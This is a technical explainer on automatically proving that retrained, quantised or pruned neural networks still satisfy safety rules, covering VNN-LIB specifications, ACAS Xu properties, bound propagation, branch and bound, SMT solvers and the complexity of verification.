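# Automated proofs that neural network updates preserve safety properties

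## What has to be proved when a network changes

Neural network verification means proving that a neural network behaves a certain way on every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. It matters for networks that steer vehicles, advise pilots or read medical scans, where one wrong output can hurt somebody. Each proof covers one particular network, but engineers often change networks that are already in service. They retrain them on new data, fine-tune them (train them briefly for a narrower purpose), compress them to fit cheaper hardware, and repair faults. After any of these changes, the existing proof no longer covers the network in use.

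In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) asked whether a network f′, tuned from a network f, keeps a safety property already proven for f. They posed the question for self-driving cars, whose perception networks need further tuning as unusual cases turn up on the road. A safety invariant is a property that every version of the network must satisfy. An update is any change to the network's weights.

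### A network as a function of its weights

A trained network is a function. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, and computes another list, such as a score for each possible label. The computation runs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum z through an activation function. Most verification research assumes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

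ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The neuron is "on" when its sum z is positive, and it passes z through unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. While every neuron stays in one state, the whole network is a linear function, and school algebra is enough to bound it. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) attribute the difficulty of proving anything about networks to the activation functions, because the switching makes the problem non-linear.

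The weights and biases, usually written θ, completely determine the function a network computes. An update replaces them with other numbers. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) write the new values as θ′ = θ + u, where u lists how much each number changes. Fine-tuning typically changes many weights slightly. Quantisation compresses a network by rounding each weight so that it can be stored with fewer digits. In a toy network from Li and Li's *MUC-G4* (2025), 1.24 becomes 1.2 and −2.35 becomes −2.4. Pruning deletes connections or whole neurons, and deleting a connection has the same effect as setting its weight to zero.

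The claim to prove about the new version always has the form "for every input x in a set X, the output f′(x) meets a condition Q." For example, Katz and colleagues studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property they proved is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. The set X is infinite here because distances, angles and speeds are continuous.

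### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons, with every bias zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

The safety rule is that y stays below 1.5. The network computes the absolute difference between its two inputs, so the proof has two cases. If x1 is at least x2, then h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = 0, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x2 is larger, then by symmetry y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The rule therefore holds with a margin of at least 0.5.

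Now suppose that someone retrains the output layer, and consider two possible results.

| Version | Output | Largest y over all inputs | Rule y < 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | h1 + h2 | 1, at (1,0) and (0,1) | holds |
| Harmless update | 1.2 h1 + 1.1 h2 | 1.2, at (1,0) | holds |
| Harmful update | 1.6 h1 + h2 | 1.6, at (1,0) | fails |

Neither verdict follows from the old proof. Its step "h2 is 0, so y = x1 − x2" relies on an output weight of exactly 1, so it is false for both 1.2 and 1.6. The only way to learn whether the conclusion still holds is to redo that step with the new weight. The size of an update does not determine whether it is safe. Setting both output weights to −100 would be a far bigger update than the two in the table, but it would be safe because y could never rise above 0.

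An update can also invalidate more than one line of the old proof. Both updates in the table leave the hidden layer unchanged, so h1 and h2 are still never on together. If the first neuron is changed to ReLU(x1 − 0.5 x2), they can be. At the input (0.8, 1), h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0.2, so the two cases of the old proof no longer describe the network. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* that even small changes to weights or biases can alter which neurons are on, and therefore the problem the prover has to solve.

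In practice, quantising a network can change whether a safety property holds. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) compares the same safety properties on the same small networks at different levels of quantisation. Some properties hold only when the numbers have enough bits, while others hold only when they have very few, so more precision does not always mean more safety.

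### Why testing does not settle it

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) note in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that developers still check updated networks mainly by measuring accuracy on a test set, partly because full verification has to start from scratch whenever a network changes even slightly.

A test set can miss violations even on the small network. If we test the harmful update at the centre of each cell in a 10-by-10 grid over the square of possible inputs, the largest value of x1 − x2 is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. This gives y = 1.44, so all 100 tests pass. The violations are in the corner where x1 exceeds x2 by at least 0.9375, which makes up 1/512 of the square. A hundred random points would miss that corner about 82% of the time.

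Testers of real networks search for failures instead of just sampling inputs. An adversarial attack starts from an ordinary input and repeatedly nudges it in whatever direction makes the output worse. This catches many failures, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 networks to misbehave at 206 inputs chosen in advance and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded any planted input that a stronger attack could find. The resulting networks pass attack-based testing despite having known violations. Because these faults were planted deliberately, the results don't show how often such faults arise by accident, but they do show that passing an attack-based test doesn't guarantee that a network is safe.

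### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is an automated prover specialised in neural networks. It takes the network, the input set and the condition, then proves that the condition holds on the whole set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without a conclusive result. A counterexample is an input in the set for which the output breaks the condition. The input (1,0) is a counterexample for the harmful update.

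A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Some authors use "sound" more strictly and also require any counterexamples it reports to be genuine. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one.

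One crude method, which is sound but incomplete, computes the range of each neuron separately. Since x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, so do h1 and h2, and y = h1 + h2 is therefore at most 2. This bound is not below 1.5, so the method returns "unknown" for a rule that is true. The bound is loose because treating the neurons separately ignores the fact that h1 and h2 cannot both be large. The same method gives a bound of 2.3 for the harmless update and 2.6 for the harmful one, so it returns "unknown" for both, and anyone who reads "unknown" as either "unsafe" or "probably fine" will be wrong about one of them.

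Scalable verifiers enclose everything the network can do in a simpler shape, which may be too loose to prove a property that is true (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*). Complete verifiers recover the lost precision by splitting the problem into cases (branch and bound), much as the hand proof above did.

Verification can take a long time. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. A naive split on n neurons yields 2ⁿ cases, or 2³⁰⁰ for a single ACAS Xu network. Good verifiers avoid nearly all of these cases, but they can still run out of time. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 60,000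 robustness questions about image classifiers. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left 2,994 of them unanswered after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the questions about one of the six networks.

A counterexample is also easier for an outsider to check than a "proved" answer, because anyone can run the network once on that input. A wrong "proved" is the more dangerous error because it has no such quick test. The competition accordingly penalizes wrong answers heavily. A correct answer of either kind earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. A method can be sound in this sense on paper while the code that implements it has bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

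### Verifiers and proof assistants

It helps to see what a verifier is proving in the logician's sense. To establish that every input obeys the rule, it takes the opposite claim, that some input breaks it, and tries to show that this is impossible. For the harmful update the formula is:

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1,
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),
y = 1.6 h1 + h2, y ≥ 1.5

If no numbers satisfy all the lines at once, the rule is a theorem. If some do, their values of x1 and x2 give a counterexample, and here x1 = 1, x2 = 0 is one. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues built, decides formulas like this, which combine linear equations and inequalities over the real numbers with ReLU. It is a theorem prover that needs no human help, but it handles only this narrow class of formulas.

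Proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle, Agda and Rocq make the opposite trade. They can express almost any mathematics, but a person, or increasingly an AI model, has to supply the argument, and the assistant checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) dates the first of these systems to the late 1980s and 1990s, when mathematicians wanted help with long arguments and large case analyses. Researchers later used Isabelle to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, relies on a small piece of trusted code, also called a kernel, to decide whether a proof is valid, so a bug elsewhere in the system should not let a false theorem through.

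In the small network, y = a·h1 + b·h2 obeys the rule for every pair of output weights a and b below 1.5. The two-case argument proves this, and writing that proof in Lean would be a modest exercise. Reluplex cannot take this statement as input, because a·h1 multiplies two unknowns and linear arithmetic allows multiplication only by constants. Reluplex does work well for proving properties of a 300-neuron network with particular weights, where a proof would be tedious to write by hand.

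So the two kinds of tool increasingly work together. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines networks inside Lean and uses Lean to check certificates from outside verifiers, so that no one has to trust the verifiers' results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes Vehicle, a language that transfers facts about a network into Agda, where they can support a proof about the system that contains it.

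### Four routes to a proof about the new version

An engineer has four ways to prove that an updated network satisfies a safety invariant. The simplest is to run the verifier on the new weights from scratch, which is how most current verifiers work according to Bosman and colleagues. The second is to reuse the old proof's case splits or intermediate bounds as a starting point and check them against the new weights, as Ugare and colleagues do with their tool IVAN. The third is to bound the difference between the two versions, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) do in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. For example, the harmless update never moves y by more than 0.2, and the original network had a margin of 0.5, so the updated network is still safe. The fourth is to certify a region of weights before any update exists, such as all pairs of output weights below 1.5, so that any later update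 inside the region is safe without a new proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compute such regions for much larger networks.

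## Writing a safety rule that a verifier can check

All four routes need the safety invariant written as a specification, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in the set. Turning an English sentence into a specification takes only a few steps, but a mistake in any of them can result in a valid proof of the wrong rule.

### From a sentence to a query

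The rule for the small network was that y stays below 1.5 whenever x1 and x2 are between 0 and 1. The input set is a box, meaning each input has a lower and an upper limit. The output condition y < 1.5 is a linear inequality, which compares a weighted sum of outputs with a constant. Most verifiers take rules written as boxes and linear inequalities, which the writer can combine with "and" and "or".

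Because a verifier searches for a violation, the writer then negates the output condition, turning y < 1.5 into y ≥ 1.5. The query is satisfiable if any input in the box meets the negated condition. Otherwise it is unsatisfiable, which is the result the engineer wants because it proves the rule.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in VNN-LIB, the standard language for these queries, people have to negate the safety rule by hand. Suppose someone forgets and writes the rule itself, y < 1.5. On the original network, the verifier finds the input (0,0), where y is 0, and returns "satisfiable", a false alarm that is easy to spot. But if an update adds 2 to the output, y is at least 2 everywhere. The faulty query is then unsatisfiable, so the network appears to pass even though it breaks the rule on every input.

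Negation also swaps "and" with "or". If a classifier must score "stop" above both "go" and "turn", an unsafe input is one where "go" or "turn" scores at least as high as "stop". If the negated rule used "and" instead, an unsatisfiable result would prove only that "stop" always outscores at least one of the other two.

### The network file and the rule file

The verifier reads the network from a file in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which stores the network's operations and weights. The rule goes in a separate VNN-LIB file. For the small network it looks like this, after an opening line that gives the VNN-LIB version:

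```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0,0] 1.5))
```

The first line declares a network named f. The second declares its input X, which has one row and two columns, and the third declares its output Y, which holds a single number. Indices start at zero, so X[0,0] is x1 and X[0,1] is x2. The first four assertions set the limits of the box, and the last is the negated rule. The verifier searches for an input that satisfies all five assertions, as (1,0) does for the harmful update.

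The word "real" also affects what the result covers. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that anyone who writes "real" explicitly permits that simplification and acknowledges that the result may not hold for the rounded computation. Replacing "real" with "float32" makes the query about 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

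The rule file contains no weights and names no particular ONNX file. The engineer supplies both files when starting the verifier, so the same rule can be rerun unchanged on every later version of the network. (Specifications in the Vehicle language are also independent of the network.) The proof applies to the ONNX file, though, and the exported network can differ from the trained one. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation lacks a proper mathematical definition even for the convolution operator, a basic part of image networks. It is therefore worth comparing the two networks' outputs on the same inputs after every update.

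### Putting two versions in one query

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB allowed only one network per query, with one input and one output. It had no formal grammar, and different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language. Daggitt announced a replacement in December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version has a formal grammar, a precise mathematical meaning for each query, and explicit number types. Its queries can also cover several networks, several inputs and outputs, and the values inside hidden layers.

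So one query can now refer to both the old and the new version. This one tests whether their outputs always differ by less than 0.5:

```
(declare-network old
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network new
  (isomorphic-to old)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))

(assert (== X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (or (>= (- V[0,0] Y[0,0]) 0.5)
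            (>= (- Y[0,0] V[0,0]) 0.5)))
```

The four assertions that limit X to the box also belong here. The two equalities give both versions the same input. Without them, the verifier could compare the old output at one point with the new output at another. The "isomorphic-to" line declares that the networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, which lets a verifier reuse results from one network when it analyses the other. Roy and colleagues intended it for retraining and quantisation. It doesn't fit an update that removes neurons, but it is optional.

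VNN-LIB 2.0 doesn't allow comparisons between different number types, so if quantisation changes a network's output type, a query can't directly compare the outputs of the original and quantised networks. Declaring everything "real" avoids this but ignores rounding, which is much of what quantisation changes.

Before version 2.0, engineers had to merge the two networks into a single ONNX file, which was not the file they would deploy. Teuber and colleagues found that tools built for comparing networks outperform verifiers used this way. Support for the new queries is still uneven. The 2026 verification competition included a set of 50 queries called "isomorphic_acasxu", available only in version 2.0. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled all 50, with 46 proofs and four counterexamples, but only three of the other twelve tools settled any.

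### A rule over a region: ACAS Xu property 3

Safety rules for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a realistic example. Each network takes five measurements and produces a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and τ, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

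MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* sets out ten properties that researchers use to test verifiers. Under property 3, if another aircraft (the intruder) is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, "directly ahead and approaching" means:

| Measurement | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
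| Intruder's heading relative to one's own | 3.10 to π radians (within 2.4° of head-on) |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

An unsafe input is one in this box where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. With the scores in the order given above, the negated condition is:

```
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2]))
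(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4]))
```

MathWorks proved the property for 42 of the 45 networks and found counterexamples for the other three. Those three networks are used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and τ has one of its three largest values. With that much time before the aircraft reach similar heights, "clear of conflict" may well be reasonable advice. The mistake could be applying the rule to these networks at all. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks, but Katz and colleagues originally checked them on only some.

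The box also covers fewer situations than the English sentence does. Inside it, the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. A network that advised "clear of conflict" at 3,000 feet would not break property 3. By volume, the box is about one forty-millionth of the networks' full input range. It matters despite its size because it covers the moments before a collision, but an engineer who reads only the English version will think the proof covers much more than it does.

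An update can preserve a rule only if the old network satisfies it, so the old network is also worth checking first. Under Property 2, "clear of conflict" must not be the least favoured advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. MathWorks found counterexamples to this rule in 39 of the 45 original networks. Those networks could be repaired to satisfy it, but they have no existing guarantee to preserve.

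### What different kinds of rule guarantee after an update

| Kind of rule | What holds for the new version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness around one input | Small changes to that input do not change the answer much | All inputs further away |
| Rule over a region | The condition holds everywhere in the region | Inputs outside the region, and anything the condition omits |
| Relation between versions | The new output stays close to the old one on the chosen inputs | Faults the old version already had |
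| Average accuracy | The share of correct answers is high enough | Which inputs the network gets wrong |

Cordeiro and colleagues define a network f as robust around an input x̂ if ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε. Here ε limits how far the input may move, and δ limits how far the output may move in response. A network that gives the same output for every input satisfies this definition, so for classifiers it is better to require the correct label throughout the neighbourhood. One of the networks that Ladner and colleagues describe correctly labels 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range, the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct for 66.0% of the images. Running the verifier again after an update shows which test images have this guarantee for the new network, but the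 proofs don't cover new photographs.

A rule that requires the new version to behave like the old one is useful when nobody can specify the correct output. It can also rule out an update that repairs a fault, because the repaired version has to behave differently on some inputs. The engineer has to exclude those inputs from the comparison or write a separate rule for them.

Average accuracy doesn't fit the "for every input" form. A single wrong answer doesn't refute a claim of 99% accuracy, so searching for one unsafe input can't check the claim. The claim also depends on how often each input occurs, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Engineers instead estimate the average from samples, which introduces sampling error. Even when the average is known exactly, a network with a high average can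 still fail dangerously. The harmful update to the small network breaks its rule on 1/512 of the square, so if all inputs are equally likely, the updated network follows the rule 99.8% of the time.

### Why "never gives harmful advice" has no encoding yet

For a chatbot, both halves of the specification are missing. The input set would have to contain every message a person might send, and no box of numbers corresponds to that set. The output condition would have to separate harmful from harmless advice using inequalities over the model's output numbers. Nobody has such a formula, partly because harm depends on what the words mean and who is reading them. For example, the right dose of a medicine for an adult may be dangerous for a child.

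The usual substitute is a second network trained on examples that people have labelled. The safeNLP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include, uses small classifiers to detect either harmful medical advice from chatbots or users asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The benchmark's creators produce variants of a sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and draw the smallest box that contains all their points. The rule requires the classifier to give every point in the box the correct label. Of 1,080 such cases, the best tools proved that the rule held in 418 and found counterexamples in the other 662.

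Even a full set of proofs would fall far short of proving the original sentence. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the chatbot's replies or the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A harmful request phrased in a way nobody anticipated may lie outside every box. Some points inside the boxes may not correspond to any sentence, so counterexamples found there may be irrelevant. The classifier was also trained to detect harm using labels, some of which are mistaken.

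Joining two networks can bring the substitute rule closer to the intended one. In another competition benchmark, cGAN, one network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the pair as one network and checks whether the estimate is close to the request. Even if the verifier proves that it is, the picture could show the vehicle at the wrong distance if the second network misjudges it.

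If a safety rule uses one neural network to judge another, retraining both changes what the rule means. The new version may then pass only because the rule has become less strict. Engineers should therefore keep the judging network fixed while they compare versions, and treat any change to it as a change to the safety rule.

### Errors that make a proof worthless

An empty input set is the simplest way to get a meaningless proof. If someone swaps the limits on x1, so that it must be at least 1 and at most 0, no input qualifies and the query is unsatisfiable for any network. Rerunning the query without the assertions about the output catches this mistake, because any permitted input should then satisfy it. A quick check that a few recorded inputs from normal operation fall within the input limits also catches sets that aren't empty but are in the wrong place.

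Wrong scaling is harder to see. Suppose the small network received its inputs as percentages, from 0 to 100, and the rule was that y stays below 150. The harmful update breaks this rule, because y reaches 160 at (100,0). If the rule file still limits the inputs to between 0 and 1, y never exceeds 1.6 and the proof succeeds, but it covers only one ten-thousandth of the real input square. To catch this error, an engineer can take a recorded case from the deployed system, convert it to the units in the rule file, run the ONNX network on it and confirm that the output matches the recorded one.

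A correctly scaled region can still be too small to matter. MetaRoom, a competition benchmark about recognising objects from a moving camera, uses movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. The best tools proved 93 of its 100 cases. These results are useful for comparing verifiers, but a robot's camera will move much further. Engineers should convert the region's limits back into physical units and compare them with the errors and movements they expect in use.

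Finally, the rule may be so weak that a useless network satisfies it. In the ACAS Xu set, properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks, while properties 5 to 10 apply to one network each and cover only five networks between them. An update could turn any of the other 40 into a network that ignores its inputs and always advises "strong left", with "clear of conflict" as its second choice, and the updated network would still satisfy every property that applies to it. None of those properties requires the aircraft to fly straight on when there is no danger.

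Before relying on a set of safety rules, an engineer can look for gaps in it by deliberately breaking a copy of the network. They can fix its output at a constant, swap two of its scores or reverse the sign of a weight, then check the result against all the rules. If a seriously broken copy passes, the set needs another rule. For ACAS Xu, a natural candidate is to apply property 10 to more networks. This property requires "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder in one specific situation, and it currently applies to only one network.

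## Running a verifier on the updated network

The most direct way to check an update is to verify the new network from scratch, by running a verifier on the new ONNX file with the old rule file. Whether the run produces an answer depends on how the verifier bounds the network's values and splits the problem into cases. An engineer who understands both can choose a suitable tool and decide what to change when a run ends without a result.

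### Bounding the harmless update

After the harmless update, the small network's output is y = 1.2 h1 + 1.1 h2, and the rule requires y to stay below 1.5. Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed on the input set. Its crudest form computes a separate interval for each neuron, which gives only y ≤ 2.3, too loose to prove the rule. Tighter forms use the sums inside the two hidden neurons, z1 = x1 − x2 and z2 = x2 − x1, which both lie between −1 and 1.

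Unstable ReLU neurons, which may be on for some inputs in the set and off for others, cause the trouble. A neuron that stays in one state needs no approximation, but both neurons in the small network are unstable.

Linear bound propagation encloses each unstable neuron between straight lines. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

because this line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1, h1 is at most (z1 + 1)/2 and h2 is at most (z2 + 1)/2. Substituting these into the output gives

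y ≤ 0.6(z1 + 1) + 0.55(z2 + 1)
= 1.15 + 0.05(x1 − x2)
≤ 1.2

That proves the rule. The method succeeds where intervals fail because it keeps x1 and x2 in the formula until the last step, so most of z1 cancels against z2. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as tight as it can.

Intervals are also the simplest example of abstract interpretation, which runs a program on a whole set of inputs using a simple shape that is certain to contain every possible result. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. If x1 = 0.5 + 0.5a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5b, then z1 = 0.5a − 0.5b and z2 is exactly its negative. Each unstable neuron adds a new unknown to cover the approximation error. On the harmless update, zonotopes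 also give a bound of 1.2. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which attach a list of linear inequalities to the shape. Star sets can be exact but need more computation.

### Splitting the cases that bounds cannot settle

Linear bounds are not always tight enough. Consider an update to the hidden layer instead, which changes the first neuron to ReLU(x1 − 0.5 x2) and leaves the output as h1 + h2. The largest possible y is still 1. Now z1 ranges from −0.5 to 1, and the straight lines give

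y ≤ (z1 + 0.5)/1.5 + (z2 + 1)/2 = (5 + x1 + x2)/6 ≤ 1.17

This is enough for the rule y < 1.5, but it would not prove a stricter rule of y < 1.1. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem at an unstable neuron and bounding each case again. Take the second neuron:

- If it is off, h2 is 0. Since h1 is at most 1, so is y.
- If it is on, h2 is exactly x2 − x1, with no approximation. The bound becomes (1 − x1 + 2 x2)/3, which is at most 1.

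The bound is below 1.1 in both cases, so the stricter rule holds. If one case had failed, the verifier would have split only that case again. A bound that proves the rule for one case also proves it for every smaller case inside it, so the verifier rarely has to check each one.

The same split proves the original rule for the harmless update without any straight lines. When x1 is at least x2, h2 is 0 and y = 1.2(x1 − x2), which is at most 1.2. Otherwise y = 1.1(x2 − x1), which is at most 1.1. But a split only helps if the bound calculation uses it. A program that records "the first neuron is on" but still computes z2 from the separate ranges of x1 and x2 again gets a range of −1 to 1 for z2 and a bound of 2.3 on y. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including the split conditions in the bound calculation.

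A verifier can also split the inputs. Cut the square of inputs into four equal quarters and apply plain intervals to each:

| Quarter | Largest z1 | Largest z2 | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 low, x2 low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| x1 high, x2 high | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| x1 high, x2 low | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| x1 low, x2 high | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |

Splitting the input region into four boxes and running an interval calculation on each proves the property, which a single calculation over the whole region could not do. This works well when there are few inputs. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits inputs and neurons at the same time.

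### Solving for a counterexample

The older approach treats the network as a set of equations and searches for a violation. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a logical search over cases with a procedure for a particular kind of arithmetic. Reluplex, the first well-known SMT solver for ReLU networks, extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It starts with trial values and repairs them one at a time, and it allows a neuron's output to disagree temporarily with its input. On the harmful update, where y = 1.6 h1 + h2, the search could go like this:

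1. Set every value to 0. The negated rule requires y ≥ 1.5, so raise y to 1.5.
2. Raise h1 to 0.9375 so that 1.6 h1 equals y.
3. Now h1 disagrees with ReLU(z1), because z1 is still 0. Raise z1 to 0.9375.
4. Raise x1 to 0.9375 to match. This makes z2 equal to −0.9375, which agrees with h2 = 0.

Every condition now holds, so the input (0.9375, 0) is a counterexample, and the solver found it without splitting. On the harmless update, the same repairs cannot finish because they would push h1, and therefore x1, to 1.25, which is outside the input range, and each further repair breaks another condition. Katz and colleagues set their solver to split on a neuron after five attempts to repair it. Both cases of the split lead to contradictions, which proves the rule.

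*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes the gain in scale to delaying splits in this way. While the solver works on the linear part of the problem, it derives bounds that often show that a neuron is stable. On ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

If a contradiction after eight nested splits depends only on the first five, the solver can undo the last three together. NeuralSAT also records the combination of neuron states that caused the contradiction, so that it never tries that combination again. In the small network, it could record that h1 and h2 are never both positive. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

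Mixed-integer programming hands the same problem to a general-purpose optimiser such as Gurobi. Each unstable neuron gets a variable b, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. For a sum z between −1 and 1, four inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ b, h ≤ z + 1 − b

The optimiser then maximises y, which gives 1.2 for the harmless update and 1.6, at (1,0), for the harmful one. The size of the violation helps whoever has to repair the network. When Katz and colleagues tried eight simple queries on ACAS Xu networks, Gurobi solved three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight in 93 seconds or less. The inequalities they gave Gurobi used a very large constant in place of the neuron's actual limits, which the inequalities above use. Tight limits make the problem easier, and α,β-CROWN computes them by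 bound propagation before it uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

Many tools run a quick attack to look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. In the harmful update, y rises as x1 increases and x2 decreases from (0.6, 0.4), so an attack that starts there and follows the slope soon reaches (1,0). SuperSimple, a basic verifier that Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, runs an attack and then linear bound propagation, without splitting. It still settled 1,551 of 3,373 competition questions in 2026, though it also gave 14 wrong answers. A first pass of this kind is sensible after any update.

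### What NP-completeness means for a particular network

Katz and colleagues proved their NP-completeness result by turning logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Nobody knows a method that solves all such formulas quickly. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with the three entries q1, q2 and q3:

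1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

The result for each clause is 1 if at least one of its entries is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds the results for all n clauses, so its output reaches n only if every clause holds. (Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) describes as coNP-hard even for networks with two layers. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely believed, some true rules have no short proof.

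So every verifier needs a time limit, and future ones probably will too. But the result concerns the worst case over all networks and doesn't predict how long any particular one will take. The competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. In 2026 four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved them all.

The number of cases can also be far smaller than 2ⁿ when a network has few inputs. *Complexity of Injectivity* uses a classical result about how planes divide space to show that m neurons in a single layer with d inputs have at most about mᵈ combinations of on and off states. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the exact formula gives about 20 billion combinations, compared with 2³⁰⁰ (a number with 91 digits). This advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*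 (2025) proves that essentially no method scales better with the number of inputs than brute-force enumeration, so practical tools have to rely on heuristics or on networks with a helpful structure. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) concludes that the problem stays hard when the weights are randomly changed, so the hardness does not depend on finely tuned weights.

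A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 competition properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of the properties let only a single pixel vary. The same tool settled only 38 of 60 questions about much smaller classifiers, but Kaulen had chosen those questions to include hard cases.

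Even two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify by increasing the number of unstable neurons without changing its outputs. Retraining could accidentally have the same effect. A verifier that proved a rule in seconds for the old version may time out on the new one, even if the two versions behave almost identically.

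### Choosing a verifier

| Tool | Main method | Hardware | Networks it handles | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branch and bound | GPU or CPU | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, transformer; ReLU and many smooth activations | Yes |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with learned conflicts | GPU | Fully connected, convolutional, small transformers | Yes |
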